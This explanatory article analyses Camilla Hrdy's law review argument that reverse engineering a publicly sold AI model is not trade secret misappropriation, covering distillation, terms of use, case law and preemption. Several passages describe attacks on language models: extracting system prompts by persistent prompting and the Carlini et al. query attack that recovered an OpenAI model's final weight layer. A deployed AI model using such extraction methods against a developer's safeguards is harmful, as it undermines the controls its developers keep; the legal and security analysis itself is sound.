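# Camilla Hrdy's "Keeping ChatGPT a Trade Secret While Selling It Too"

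## The article and the trade secret law behind it

"Keeping ChatGPT a Trade Secret While Selling It Too" is a 2025 law review article by Camilla Hrdy, a professor at Rutgers Law School. It examines the legal protection of generative AI, systems that produce text, images or computer code on request. A trade secret is valuable information that its owner keeps secret, and it stops being a trade secret once it gets out. ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI has offered since 2022, is open to the general public, including engineers at rival firms. In *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), a post for the blog Written Description, Hrdy asked how a company can protect its AI technology through trade secret law while selling AI products to everyone.

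According to a summary published by Rutgers Law, Hrdy expects the developers of products like ChatGPT to combine trade secret law with contract law by making users accept terms that restrict reverse engineering (working out how a finished product operates) and sometimes competition. Some older software cases suggest that a user who breaks such terms commits trade secret misappropriation, the legal wrong of taking or exploiting another's secret, as well as breach of contract. Hrdy argues that the Defend Trade Secrets Act (DTSA), a 2016 federal statute, makes reverse engineering lawful and overrides any contrary state law, so people who reverse engineer a publicly distributed model are not misappropriators, even if the standard terms prohibit it.

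Hrdy's claim concerns whether violating the terms brings the heavier liability of trade secret law on top of any liability for breach of contract. She does not argue that the terms are void. In a guest post about *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* on the patent law blog Patently-O, Hrdy (2025) expressly left open that a company could enforce them as a contract.

Hrdy first circulated the article in 2024 as a draft on SSRN, an online repository for working papers (no. 4879849). The final version appears on pages 75 to 164 of volume 40 of the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* (2025), and the link in Hrdy's *Resume* leads to an issue dated March 2025. Rutgers posts from 2024 and November 2025 mistakenly use "Law Review" instead of "Law Journal" in the journal's name. The correct name is in the journal's *40.4 Front Matter* (2025).

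Hrdy's draft predates the two disputes that made its question a practical one. In early 2025, OpenAI complained that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had used ChatGPT's answers to help build a competing model. That February, OpenEvidence, a medical AI company, sued a competitor for extracting its secrets through a chat window. When Hrdy began, the closest precedents concerned ordinary software.

Hrdy had worked on secrecy and contracts for years before writing the article. She taught intellectual property law at the University of Akron from 2016 until 2024, when she moved to Rutgers, where her courses include contracts and trade secrets. Since 2021 she has been a senior editor on a drafting team about protecting trade secrets through contracts at the Sedona Conference, a legal research institute.

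Two of Hrdy's earlier articles lead fairly directly to this one. In "Abandoning Trade Secrets" (2021), Hrdy and Lemley disputed the conventional view that a secret such as the Coca-Cola formula can last as long as its owner keeps it quiet. They argued that a company can also abandon a secret by ceasing to derive economic value from it, and that employees who know it should then be free to use or reveal it. In "Beyond Trade Secrecy" (2024), Hrdy and Christopher Seaman examined confidentiality agreements that reach further than trade secret law and so work like noncompetes, the clauses that stop a departing employee from joining a rival. The Federal Trade Commission cited that article in its 2024 rule on noncompetes. The ChatGPT article extends the same concern to customers, who accept their terms with a click and cannot bargain.

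### What counts as a trade secret

Congress made the theft of trade secrets a federal crime in 1996. Twenty years later, the DTSA let owners bring civil claims in federal court as well. State trade secret laws, most of them versions of a 1979 model law, remain in force. An owner with a civil case can choose between federal and state law, according to the US Patent and Trademark Office's *Intellectual Property Toolkit*.

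The federal definition is in section 1839(3) of the U.S. Code's *Title 18*. It opens very broadly, with all forms and types of financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information, and its examples include formulas, methods, programs and codes. Information of this kind is a trade secret on two conditions:

- The owner has taken "reasonable measures to keep such information secret".
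- The information has independent economic value, actual or potential, because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily ascertain it through proper means.

Both conditions apply to the information behind a product, not the product itself. This distinction resolves much of the puzzle in Hrdy's title. Coca-Cola, for example, sells its drink in supermarkets without giving away the formula, which it keeps in a vault. The owner does not need perfect security. The patent office's guide lists locked rooms, passwords, staff training and confidentiality agreements as examples of reasonable effort, and what is reasonable depends on the company and the secret. Trade secrets are not registered, so a company can be certain it has one only when a court agrees. If the information stops meeting any of the conditions, the owner loses the protection permanently.

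Until 2016, the federal test for secrecy was whether "the public" knew the information or could readily ascertain it. Congress then replaced "the public" with another person who can obtain economic value from the information. For ChatGPT, the relevant people are those who could exploit its workings, chiefly engineers at competing laboratories. A training technique they all know is not a trade secret, even if nobody else knows it.

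### Misappropriation and the freedom to reverse engineer

Trade secret law gives a company a claim against people who misappropriate its secret, not against everyone who learns it. Section 1839(5) defines two kinds of misappropriation. The first is acquiring a secret while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone obtained it by improper means. The second is disclosing or using a secret without consent, if the person got it by improper means or had reason to know that it came from someone who did, or that it came with a duty to keep it confidential or limit its use. Someone who receives a secret by accident can also be liable for later using it if they learn of the mistake before materially changing position.

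The second branch covers people who never dealt with the owner. If an engineer leaves with confidential files and a new employer uses them, knowing where they came from, the owner can sue the employer too. A contract claim can ordinarily be brought only against a party to the contract. The remedies for misappropriation also differ from those for breach of contract. A federal court can issue an injunction and award either the owner's losses and the defendant's unjust gains or a reasonable royalty. If the misappropriation was wilful and malicious, the court can also award as much as twice that amount in additional damages, plus the owner's legal fees. These differences make it important to a rival of OpenAI whether breaking the terms of use is only a breach of contract or also misappropriation.

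Everything then depends on the meaning of "improper means", which section 1839(6) defines. The term includes theft, bribery, misrepresentation, espionage, and breaching a duty to maintain secrecy or inducing someone else to breach one. It excludes reverse engineering, deriving the information independently and "any other lawful means of acquisition". Hrdy bases her argument on this exclusion.

Suppose a company sells an espresso machine that holds its water temperature unusually steady, and keeps the design of the heating valve secret. A competitor buys the machine, takes it apart, measures the valve and builds a similar one. The competitor now profits from the secret but has not violated trade secret law. If it had instead bribed one of the company's engineers for the drawings, or obtained them by pretending to want a joint venture, it would have misappropriated the secret. According to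 the patent office's guide, the competitor must also lawfully possess the machine before taking it apart.

Reverse engineering also bears on whether a trade secret exists at all. If any competent engineer could understand the valve after removing four screws, its design is readily ascertainable through proper means and was never a trade secret. The design remains a trade secret if working it out takes a skilled team six months, and the company can still sue someone who steals it, though not the team. A developer of AI models therefore has two reasons to want its product to be hard to reverse engineer. Easy extraction may mean there is no trade secret, and the developer has no claim against anyone who extracts the secret lawfully.

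### The contrast with patents

A patent gives an inventor the right to exclude others from using an invention for up to 20 years, whether they copy it, reverse engineer it or arrive at the same idea independently. In return, the inventor has to describe the invention fully enough for others in the field to make and use it. Trade secret protection has no fixed term and requires no disclosure, but it gives no right against anyone who gets the information honestly, for example by taking a product apart.

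The Supreme Court relied on this difference in *Kewanee Oil Co. v. Bicron Corp.* (1974). A division of Kewanee had spent more than $1 million learning to grow a 17-inch crystal for detecting radiation. Former employees who had signed confidentiality agreements set up or joined a rival firm, which grew one too within a year of its founding. The Court held that Ohio could protect the process as a trade secret, even though federal patent law offered inventors protection only in exchange for disclosure. Chief Justice Burger reasoned that trade secret law was too weak to discourage inventors from seeking patents. He wrote that patent law acts as a barrier, while trade secret law "functions relatively as a sieve", in part because it permits reverse engineering, which he defined as starting with the known product and working backward to the process behind it.

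Burger thought someone with a clearly patentable invention was very unlikely to rely on secrecy. Justice Marshall agreed with the result but disagreed on this point. He pointed out that trade secret protection has no time limit, so an inventor might prefer it to a patent, which then lasted 17 years.

Hrdy's account of AI companies is closer to Marshall's view. In her Written Description post she concluded that the usual considerations favour secrecy for at least some parts of an AI system, mainly because they are easy to keep secret. Patent applications can become public after 18 months, examiners may reject software claims as abstract ideas, and a patent owner would struggle to detect infringement inside somebody else's model. Patent law also requires a human inventor, which trade secret law does not. The developers' preference for secrecy does not prove Burger wrong, because he had clearly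 patentable inventions in mind, and the doubts about eligibility mean that much of this technology may not be clearly patentable. But if companies are going to rely on trade secret law for some of their most valuable technology, they have good reason to try to stop the reverse engineering it permits, and a clause against it in the terms of use is an obvious way to do so.

### What the user of a closed-source model receives

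The espresso machine is an imperfect comparison for ChatGPT, because the buyer of a machine takes the mechanism home. ChatGPT is a closed-source model. Its users type a request into a web page or an app, or have their own software send one through a programming interface; OpenAI's computers do the work, and only the output comes back. Several things stay behind with the developer:

- The model weights, which are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. They are the product of training, the long and costly process in which a computer adjusts them against a mass of examples.
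- The code that trains and runs the model.
- The training data, meaning the examples themselves.
- The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer gives the model to guide its answers. It is ordinary text, which the model receives together with each user's request.

Developers of open models release some of this. Meta has published weights for its Llama models, and OpenAI has done so for an open model of its own while holding back those of the others behind ChatGPT. Hrdy takes the choice as a sign of what the companies themselves regard as trade secrets, since the weights are a large part of what they hand over when they call a model open. (Whether a court would agree, for weights or anything else on the list, is a separate matter.)

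An outsider who has none of these parts and wants to learn from ChatGPT has to work from its answers. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires similar abilities. Typically, a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher" on particular tasks, which costs much less than training from scratch.

Hrdy distinguishes distillation from a model extraction attack, which uses systematic queries more aggressively to replicate everything the target model can do. She calls the difference nuanced, though, and notes that some sources treat distillation as a form of extraction. It took her a while to find anyone who saw either as a serious legal problem. Hrdy recalled that when she asked a panel at a 2023 trade secret conference at Georgetown whether ChatGPT could be reverse engineered, several panelists laughed. The AI experts she consulted told her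 much the same. One of her students at Akron, Devin Owens, who was trained in computer science as well as patent law, insisted that it could be done. Owens later wrote that AI models are so vulnerable to extraction that nobody can really own them.

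## What OpenAI can keep secret once ChatGPT is on sale

A trade secret claim is narrower than Owens's conclusion, which treats an AI model as one thing that somebody either owns or does not. OpenAI would have to identify particular information, such as the weights of one model or a method of cleaning training data, and show that it meets every part of the federal definition. Some components of ChatGPT easily meet that definition, but others probably don't.

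OpenAI's trade secret claims are most likely to fail on the requirement that the information not be readily ascertainable. In *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, threw out a $40 million award to Comet, a maker of components for chip manufacturing, because the trial judge had misinstructed the jury on this requirement. The judge had told the jury that XP, the defendant, had to prove that Comet's secrets were readily ascertainable, when the DTSA required Comet to prove that they were not.

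The question is also hypothetical. The jury found that XP took the secrets wilfully and maliciously, but IPWatchdog's *Reverse Engineering, 'Readily Ascertainable', and the Burden of Proof* (2026) explains that this finding did not settle what XP or others could have worked out for themselves. An employee who took one of OpenAI's system prompts could therefore argue that any competent user could have got the same text from the chatbot. OpenAI would do better on this point under California's statute, which makes the defendant prove that the secret was readily ascertainable. Comet dropped its California claim during the trial to simplify the case.

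### The precedent from compiled software

Hrdy expects courts to start from the cases on ordinary software. Programmers write source code in a language that people can read, and a compiler turns it into object code, which a computer can run but a person can barely follow. Buyers usually receive only the object code. Courts have let sellers claim the source code as a trade secret even after distributing a program widely, because it is difficult to work out the source code from the object code.

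A California appeals court relied on this division in *Silvaco Data Systems v. Intel Corp.* (2010). Silvaco, which sold software for simulating electronic circuits, accused a competitor, Circuit Semantics, of using Silvaco's source code to build a rival program. It then sued Intel, which had bought that program. The court accepted that source code can be a trade secret. But Intel had only run the compiled version, so it had neither learned the secret nor used it, just as someone who eats a pie does not use the recipe. The court also said that characteristics anyone can observe by running a finished program are not secret.

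Several other courts have rejected trade secret claims to what users can see. *What Is Ready Ascertainability?* (Charles Tait Graves, 2025) collects a number of these cases. In *IDX v. Epic* (2002), the Seventh Circuit refused to protect a program's user interface, saying that "things that any user or passer-by sees at a glance" are readily ascertainable. In *LinkCo v. Fujitsu* (2002), a New York federal court held that a software architecture could not be a trade secret if the public would easily discover its elements once the product was on the market. *Warehouse Solutions v. Integrated Logistics* (2015) is the closest to ChatGPT, because the program's users needed an ID and password. The Eleventh Circuit still ruled for the defendants, since the program's look and operation were apparent to everyone who logged in.

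OpenAI has one advantage over companies that sell compiled software, which give every buyer object code to reverse engineer. OpenAI keeps the code that runs its model on its own servers, so customers do not receive it in any form. (The ChatGPT apps for phones and computers are compiled programs, but they do not contain the model.) This matters more as reverse engineering gets easier. Greenberg Traurig's *Trade Secrets Year in Review* reports that AI has made reverse engineering software easier than ever, and suggests that this could change what courts regard as readily ascertainable.

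In *Trade Secrets 2026*, Adam Gershenson and Audrey Pope (2026) compare a system prompt to source code because both control how a product behaves and both are meant to be hidden from users. But developers build language models to give complete and helpful answers, so a user may be able to trick one into revealing its system prompt, which weakens the analogy. If someone with legitimate access gets the prompt by asking persistently, Gershenson and Pope think a court could well find it readily ascertainable.

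A hosted model's answers can also reveal technical details of how its developer built it, even when nobody asks the model to describe them. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues queried two older OpenAI models through the ordinary programming interface and analysed the numerical scores returned with the text. For less than $20, they recovered each model's entire final layer of weights, and with it the width of the network, which OpenAI had not disclosed. OpenAI then changed the interface to obstruct the attack. The experiment did not recover the rest of the weights, so it is evidence of partial leakage rather than wholesale copying.

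### ChatGPT part by part

Applied to each part of ChatGPT, the federal definition gives roughly these results:

| Part | Generally known to rivals? | Readily ascertainable? | Valuable because secret? | Reasonably guarded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Published ones, yes | In-house ones, probably not | In-house ones, yes | Yes, if few staff have access |
| Source code | No | No | Yes | Yes |
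| Training data | Much of the raw material | Raw material partly; the selection probably not | Selection and private data, yes | Probably |
| Architecture and training methods | In outline | Some details | Unpublished details, yes | Probably |
| Weights of closed models | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| System prompt | Only if it has leaked | Often, by prompting | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| Outputs and visible features | Yes | Yes | No | No |

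OpenAI's best claims are to its source code and the weights of its closed models. The weights are valuable because a competitor who had them could run the model without paying to train it. Distillation does not make them readily ascertainable. As Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* points out, a distiller doesn't need to steal the weights. The resulting model has similar abilities but different weights, so to bring a trade secret claim against a distiller, OpenAI would have to identify some other secret in what ChatGPT's answers convey.

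Training data is harder to classify. A public web page does not become secret because OpenAI copied it. Any secret would lie in the data that OpenAI commissioned or bought privately, and in its choices about which data to include and how much of each kind to use. A model that occasionally repeats a passage from its training data reveals that passage but not those choices.

The same problem arises with algorithms, architecture and training methods. The general design of these models, the transformer, has been public since Google researchers described it in 2017, and much of the research on training them is public too. OpenAI might claim a particular combination of known techniques as its secret. Trade secret law recognises combinations, but Graves warns against claiming one by merely listing the features two products share. In his view, a valid combination has to work as a unit, and engineers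 should be free to use elements they can easily gather from several public sources. A tested recipe that specifies the order, proportions and settings of a training run could qualify, but a list of five techniques from published papers should not, even if no single paper contains all five.

Of the parts of ChatGPT that OpenAI keeps hidden, the system prompt has the weakest claim to being a trade secret. Hrdy questioned such claims when writing about OpenEvidence, which calls its own system prompt a "crown jewel". She asked how many attempts it takes to extract a prompt and whether the prompt really draws economic value from being secret. There is some reason to doubt that it does, since Anthropic, which makes the competing chatbot Claude, has published the system prompts for its consumer apps. A prompt that encodes years of specialist knowledge would have a stronger claim than one that sets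 the date and the tone.

### How easy is too easy

Neither the DTSA nor the cases set a fixed number of hours that reverse engineering must take before information stops being readily ascertainable. Two decisions that Graves cites suggest the range. In *Flotec v. Southern Research* (1998), engineers could take a complete set of measurements from the other side's product within a few hours, and the court found no trade secret in the finished product. A Michigan court reached the opposite result in *Kubik v. Hull* (1974), where the product was hard to obtain and reverse engineering would have taken between 30 hours and four months. By that standard, a system prompt that someone can extract in an afternoon probably wouldn't qualify as a trade secret, but a training recipe that a skilled team needs a year to reconstruct would.

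A trade secret may become readily ascertainable while a product is on sale, even if the company leaks nothing. Carlini and colleagues had to invent their method, which took expertise that few people have. After they published it, a competent engineer could have repeated the work for the price of the queries if OpenAI had not changed the interface.

Easy extraction also counts against the owner under the separate requirement to take reasonable measures to protect secrecy. In her Written Description post, Hrdy says that information anyone can get out of an AI system by simple prompting, without much time, cost or effort, is arguably not reasonably protected. She adds that some courts have held that a company forfeited secrecy by releasing plainly visible software features without a confidentiality provision. Otherwise, she reports, courts are generous to owners and give considerable weight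 to passwords, compiled code, other cybersecurity measures and terms of use.

Lawyers have begun to turn these standards into advice. Greenberg Traurig's *Reverse Engineering in the Age of AI* (2025) recommends filtering a model's inputs and outputs, and "sandwiching" a user's request between two sets of the developer's instructions so that the request is less likely to override them. It also recommends older precautions, such as restricting which employees can see source code. Gershenson and Pope note that better defences make extraction less likely and also strengthen the argument that the information was a trade secret. These defences cannot protect features that the company wants every customer to see.

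### What happens when a developer publishes the weights

A developer that posts a model's weights for anyone to download loses trade secret protection for them, because competitors have the information and the developer has stopped guarding it. Taking the file down later would not restore the protection. This applies to the weights Meta has released for its Llama models and to those of OpenAI's open model. A licence may still limit what people can do with the weights, but it does not make them secret again.

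Releasing a model's weights ends trade secrecy only for what the release reveals. That generally includes the architecture, because nobody can run the weights without knowing it. The weights file does not list the training data or record earlier failed experiments, so the developer can still treat both as secrets. Other models' weights can also remain secret. OpenAI can release an open model and still sue someone who steals the weights behind ChatGPT, although it could not claim as secrets any techniques that the open model had already disclosed.

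### Why developers may still prefer secrecy to patents

Hrdy expects developers to choose secrecy mainly because it is so easy to maintain, and this reasoning applies to the parts of ChatGPT that never leave OpenAI's servers. She also credits Ken Corsello with the argument that a patent is worth little for an algorithm that qualifies as a trade secret. To qualify, the algorithm must not be readily discoverable by outsiders, so its owner would have just as much trouble discovering that a competitor was using it and would not know when to enforce the patent.

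Trade secrecy also covers things that copyright and patent law may not. Hrdy notes in *Trade Secrecy Meets Generative AI* that both require a human creator. Secrecy can still protect a training method that an AI system devised by itself, and it may also help protect weights, which are produced by an automated process rather than written by a person.

Patents make the most sense for inventions that a competitor can see or extract. Schwegman Lundberg & Woessner's *Can You Actually Keep It Secret?* tells clients that a secret is gone once a competitor reverse engineers it. That goes slightly too far, because a competitor who keeps quiet about the secret has not made it generally known. Still, only a patent could stop that competitor from using the invention. A new way for users to interact with ChatGPT would be a candidate for a patent, if it met the other requirements, because secrecy could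 not protect it after launch.

OpenAI may have only about a year from a model's launch to decide which of its secret training methods to patent. *The Secret Is Out* (Hemmelgarn, 2024) describes a Federal Circuit ruling that an inventor who sells a product made by a secret process cannot patent that process more than a year after the first sale. The court was partly concerned that inventors would otherwise get years of secrecy followed by a full patent term. OpenAI would face the same deadline if courts apply the rule to a model sold as a service.

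### Hrdy's later work on what a sale does to secrecy

Patent lawyers call this rule the on-sale bar, and Hrdy has since argued that trade secret law has something close to it. Her résumé lists "Trade Secret Law's On-Sale Bar" as forthcoming in the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* in 2026 and links to a draft on SSRN (no. 6506705). She presented the work at a conference in Chicago in August 2025, where, according to Rutgers Law's account of the talk, one of her examples was *Insulet v. EOFlow* (2024). In that case, the Federal Circuit allowed evidence about reverse engineering to be used to challenge whether the features of a wearable insulin pump were secret.

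In the public abstract of *Trade Secret Law's On-Sale Bar*, Hrdy still accepts that selling a product need not give away the secrets behind it. But she proposes that courts presume public distribution has made any secrets embedded in a product readily ascertainable. The owner could rebut this presumption by proving that reverse engineering would be costly or slow. She reads the case law and the drafting history of the model state statute as allowing "readily" to mean up to a few months. She would also have courts consider how long the product has been on the market. If a secret would take three months to extract and the product has been available for fifty years, the information has probably entered the public domain.

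This is a stricter view of what a sale does, but not a reversal. The ChatGPT article defends people who reverse engineer a product, while the later article would also deny the owner a claim against a thief if the information was easy enough to extract. After *Comet*, owners suing under the DTSA in the Ninth Circuit already have to prove that their secrets are not readily ascertainable, so the presumption would add less there than under California's statute. OpenAI could easily rebut it for source code that no customer receives, but would struggle to do so for a system prompt that users can extract in minutes. Time on the market may matter less for AI than for soft drinks because developers replace their models so often.

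Unlike Hrdy, Graves reserves "readily ascertainable" for information that people in the field can gather from several public sources, and treats reverse engineering as a separate matter. He agrees that a seller loses any secret visible on simple inspection, which he calls the "sale on the open market rule". They disagree about information that takes some work to extract, perhaps a week of careful prompting. Hrdy's approach would deny it trade secret status if the work was quick and cheap enough. Graves would analyse the work as reverse engineering, and he leaves open whether a defendant can rely on the mere possibility of doing it. The Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Comet* is closer to Hrdy, because the court considered what XP or others could have reverse engineered when it discussed whether Comet's secrets were readily ascertainable.

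## Whether terms of use can turn reverse engineering into misappropriation

OpenAI requires every individual user of ChatGPT to accept its terms of use. The current version took effect on January 1, 2026. Users may not reverse engineer the service, try to discover its source code or "underlying components" (including its models, algorithms and systems), or help anyone else do so. They also may not extract data or output automatically, or use output "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2024) had the same clauses, and *OpenAI Terms of Use* (2026) by ConductAtlas, a service that monitors company terms, shows no change as of October 2026.

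The substance of OpenAI's terms has hardly changed since Hrdy began work on the article. The *Terms of Use* (2023) already banned reverse engineering and competing models, in more technical language than the current terms. By the end of 2024 OpenAI had added the ban on helping others. Businesses and software developers have separate terms. OpenAI's *Business Terms* (2023) prohibited "model extraction or stealing attacks", but let customers train models on ChatGPT's output if the models mainly sorted or classified data. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* page now directs these customers to a services agreement.

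The clause against reverse engineering has an exception for cases where the law forbids such a restriction, as European Union law does for some decompiling of software, but the clause against competing models does not. Hrdy's argument would not trigger the exception, because she does not claim that federal law bars OpenAI from imposing the restriction.

### What the label is worth

Suppose user A accepts ChatGPT's terms and collects many answers, from which an expert can work out a training method that OpenAI has kept secret. A passes the answers to company B, which has never accepted the terms. B knows how A got the answers and uses them to train a rival model. OpenAI can prove that it lost $200,000 in sales, and B has made a further $5 million from the method.

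Under contract law alone, A owes OpenAI the $200,000. California, whose law governs OpenAI's terms, does not allow punitive damages for breach of contract. B has no contract with OpenAI, so OpenAI would need some other claim against B, such as that B induced A to break the terms.

If breaking the terms counts as improper means, A has also misappropriated a trade secret, and so has B, because it used the secret while knowing where it came from. A federal court could order B to stop using the method and award OpenAI $5.2 million, the sum of OpenAI's loss and B's gain. If B acted wilfully and maliciously, the court could add up to twice that amount, for a total of up to $15.6 million, plus legal fees. According to Gatto's *Can You Keep an AI Secret?*, many recent trade secret awards have exceeded $100 million.

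| Approach | A's liability | B's liability | Most that OpenAI could recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract law alone | Breach of contract | None, unless B induced the breach | $200,000 from A |
| Breaking the terms is improper means | Breach of contract and misappropriation | Misappropriation | $15.6 million plus legal fees, and an injunction |
| Hrdy's view | Breach of contract | None under trade secret law | $200,000 from A |

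On Hrdy's view, OpenAI has only the remedies that contract law gives it. Even if B knows that A breached the terms of use, B can be liable for using A's material only if A got it improperly or owed OpenAI a duty to keep it secret or limit its use.

### The precedents against Hrdy

*Compulife Software v. Newman* is the hardest precedent for Hrdy to answer. Compulife keeps a database of life insurance premiums and lets the public look up individual quotes on a free website. Its competitors hired a hacker, whose bot requested quotes for every combination of customer details in two zip codes. It collected more than 43 million quotes in four days, which would have taken people thousands of hours. In 2020 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Alabama, Florida and Georgia, set aside a judgment for the competitors. It reasoned that Compulife had let anyone look up quotes by hand, but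 that using a bot to take more than any person could might well be improper means. Compulife then won in the trial court, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld the finding of misappropriation in 2024.

Compulife sued under both the DTSA and Florida's trade secret statute. In its 2020 opinion, the court took its definition of improper means from the Florida statute, which does not mention reverse engineering. It also relied on *du Pont v. Christopher* (1970), in which another appeals court, applying Texas law, held that photographing an unfinished chemical plant from a plane was improper even though the plane was in public airspace. That reasoning is harder to reconcile with the DTSA, which excludes reverse engineering and "any other lawful means of acquisition" from its definition of improper means.

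Neither *Compulife* ruling rested on a breach of terms of use, so the case gives little support to the idea that a contract can make reverse engineering improper. But it also shows the limits of Hrdy's argument, because if a court considers A's method improper in itself, A can be liable whatever the terms say, and B can then be liable too.

Still, ChatGPT differs from Compulife's website in two ways that would help A. Compulife's secret was the database, and the bot copied a large part of it. ChatGPT composes its answers on request, so someone who collects millions of them has not copied a secret store of answers. OpenAI also sells automated access to its models through its programming interface, so it is harder to argue that those customers had permission to ask only as many questions as a person could type.

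Some courts, however, have held that getting information by knowingly violating terms of use is improper by definition, as Hrdy acknowledged in her Patently-O post. She also wrote in *Trade Secrecy Meets Generative AI* that courts might treat distillation as misappropriation, because they have ruled against data scraping in software cases, especially where the terms prohibited it. Her argument about federal law is thus about how courts should rule, and she does not confidently predict that they will rule that way.

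Gershenson and Pope think future courts may well regard prompts designed to extract hidden instructions as improper, particularly when they violate a platform's terms. They say this would fit the DTSA, which counts breach of an existing duty as an improper means. But the statute specifies a duty "to maintain secrecy". A promise not to reverse engineer a product is different from a promise to keep its contents secret, and someone who tries to reverse engineer it but never learns the secret has broken only the first promise.

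OpenAI might argue that its terms create a duty of secrecy anyway. Hrdy considered that argument in the Patently-O post because OpenEvidence's terms describe its software as containing confidential information. She thought courts were unlikely to find a duty of confidentiality in a mass-market contract that users cannot negotiate. OpenAI's clause against competing models raises a different problem, since misappropriation also includes using a secret acquired under a duty to limit its use. But the clause limits what users do with ChatGPT's output, which OpenAI gives them openly. To rely on this part of the definition, OpenAI would have to show that the clause also limits the use of a secret that users can only infer from the output.

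### Hrdy's argument from federal law

In Rutgers Law's summary, Hrdy's argument has three steps:

1. The DTSA makes clear that reverse engineering is legal under federal law.
2. A state law that turns lawful reverse engineering into trade secret misappropriation conflicts with the DTSA.
3. The Supremacy Clause, the part of the Constitution that puts federal law above state law, displaces the conflicting state law. Lawyers call this preemption.

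Hrdy does not need all three steps against every claim. If OpenAI sued A under the DTSA, A could rely on the first step alone, because the court would apply the federal definition of improper means. OpenAI could argue that Congress used "reverse engineering" to mean only reverse engineering that is lawful in every respect, including under contract. A could answer that the phrase "any other lawful means" implies that the means listed before it, including reverse engineering, are lawful, and that the exclusion contains no exception for people who promised not to reverse engineer. A has the better argument on the wording, provided A got access to ChatGPT honestly.

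Computer crime law also supports, by analogy, the view that breaching terms of use does not by itself turn reverse engineering into misappropriation. Hrdy notes that the Supreme Court has indicated that violating a contract does not necessarily violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. If a breach were enough in either setting, a company could decide, by drafting its own terms, what conduct exposes its customers to liability well beyond contract damages.

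The second and third steps matter if OpenAI sues under state law. They would displace only the state rule that makes reverse engineering a form of misappropriation. OpenAI could still sue A for breach of contract, because that claim does not depend on whether A used improper means. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), for example, the Federal Circuit upheld a contract claim against a company that had reverse engineered a competitor's software despite a licence forbidding it. The court held that copyright law did not preempt the claim.

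### The objection from section 1838

Under section 1838 of the same chapter of federal law, the chapter "shall not be construed to preempt or displace any other remedies" for the misappropriation of a trade secret, including remedies under state law. Hrdy once took this at face value, quoting the section in Written Description's *Major Issues in Trade Secret Law, Part 1* (2017) and writing that the DTSA does not preempt state trade secret law. She also thought federal courts should generally follow state decisions on what counts as improper means, to avoid wasting a century of case law.

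In the same post, Hrdy set out both sides of a dispute about the word "lawful" in the federal exclusion, which does not appear in the model state law. A trade secret owner could argue that Congress was protecting only methods such as reverse engineering and independent creation, and did not mean to override state decisions like *Christopher*. A defendant could reply that Congress had told courts not to follow state law on this point. Even the owner's argument treats reverse engineering as lawful. The defendant's reply concerned only claims under the DTSA, while Hrdy's later argument would also displace claims under state law.

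Section 1838 is a serious obstacle to that further step, and the Rutgers summary contains no answer to it. When Congress passed the DTSA in 2016, it added one exception to the section, for a provision that protects whistleblowers from liability under both federal and state trade secret law. Congress therefore knew how to override state law, but it did not do so for reverse engineers.

Hrdy could reply that section 1838 preserves only remedies for "misappropriation", and that reverse engineering is not misappropriation. This assumes that the word has its federal meaning even when a state is defining its own law. Section 1838 would then preserve state remedies only for conduct that the DTSA already covers, which would be odd for a provision meant to leave state law in place. Hrdy could also cite *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), in which the Supreme Court held that a clause preserving state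 lawsuits did not stop federal law from displacing conflicting state rules. But section 1838 explicitly mentions preemption, unlike the clause in *Geier*.

Patent law gives Hrdy a stronger argument, because section 1838 limits only the effect of its own chapter. The Supreme Court relied on the freedom to reverse engineer in *Kewanee*, and again in *Bonito Boats v. Thunder Craft* (1989), when it struck down a Florida law that banned using a finished boat hull to make a mould for copies. The Court reasoned that a state may not give an unpatented product on public sale the kind of protection that Congress reserves for patents.

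This argument works better for B than for A. Florida's law bound everyone, while terms of use bind only the people who accept them, so a court could see A's liability as the result of a bargain. But if a state let OpenAI sue B over a clause that only A accepted, the clause would begin to restrict people who never agreed to it, as Florida's law did.

### California, Texas and the word "alone"

Hrdy may not need preemption in California. The state's trade secret statute provides that "reverse engineering or independent derivation alone shall not be considered improper means". OpenAI could argue that A did not reverse engineer "alone", since A also broke a contract. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a federal court in California rejected much the same argument. Aqua Connect alleged that a competitor had downloaded a trial version of its software, accepted the licence and then breached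 it by reverse engineering the program. The court dismissed the trade secret claim, holding that the licence did not make reverse engineering improper under California law. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) applies the same principle to prompts that break an AI company's terms.

The California Supreme Court considered a situation close to B's in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2003). The association alleged that a Norwegian teenager, Jon Johansen, had worked out the encryption on DVDs by reverse engineering software whose licence prohibited it. Andrew Bunner, who had not accepted that licence, posted the resulting program on his website. The majority assumed that Bunner had misappropriated a trade secret and considered whether an injunction would violate his freedom of speech. Justice Moreno, writing separately, objected that no authority allowed a company to use a consumer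 form contract to redefine improper means and then sue someone who was not a party to it. His opinion does not bind other courts, but it reaches a conclusion very close to Hrdy's without relying on the DTSA.

California's statute also leaves contractual remedies intact, so A could still owe damages for breaking the terms. But OpenAI could find it difficult to sue B for inducing A's breach, because California courts have read the statute to displace many other tort claims based on taking secret information.

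Texas is a better test of Hrdy's theory. Daily Journal's *Is Reverse Engineering Misappropriation of Trade Secrets?* notes that the Texas statute defines reverse engineering as studying, analysing or disassembling a product to discover details such as its design or source code. But the statute counts reverse engineering as a proper means "unless prohibited". If a court decided that a ban in standard terms was such a prohibition, the same act could be lawful under the DTSA and misappropriation under Texas law. This is the conflict Hrdy describes, and section 1838 would support OpenAI.

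Contracts that prohibit reverse engineering were a concern before ChatGPT. Deepa Varadarajan (2018) included them among the ways companies use contracts to escape the limits of trade secret law, alongside noncompetes and agreements covering information that is not secret. She discussed preemption as a possible check on these contracts and considered its limits.

### Whether the terms are enforceable at all

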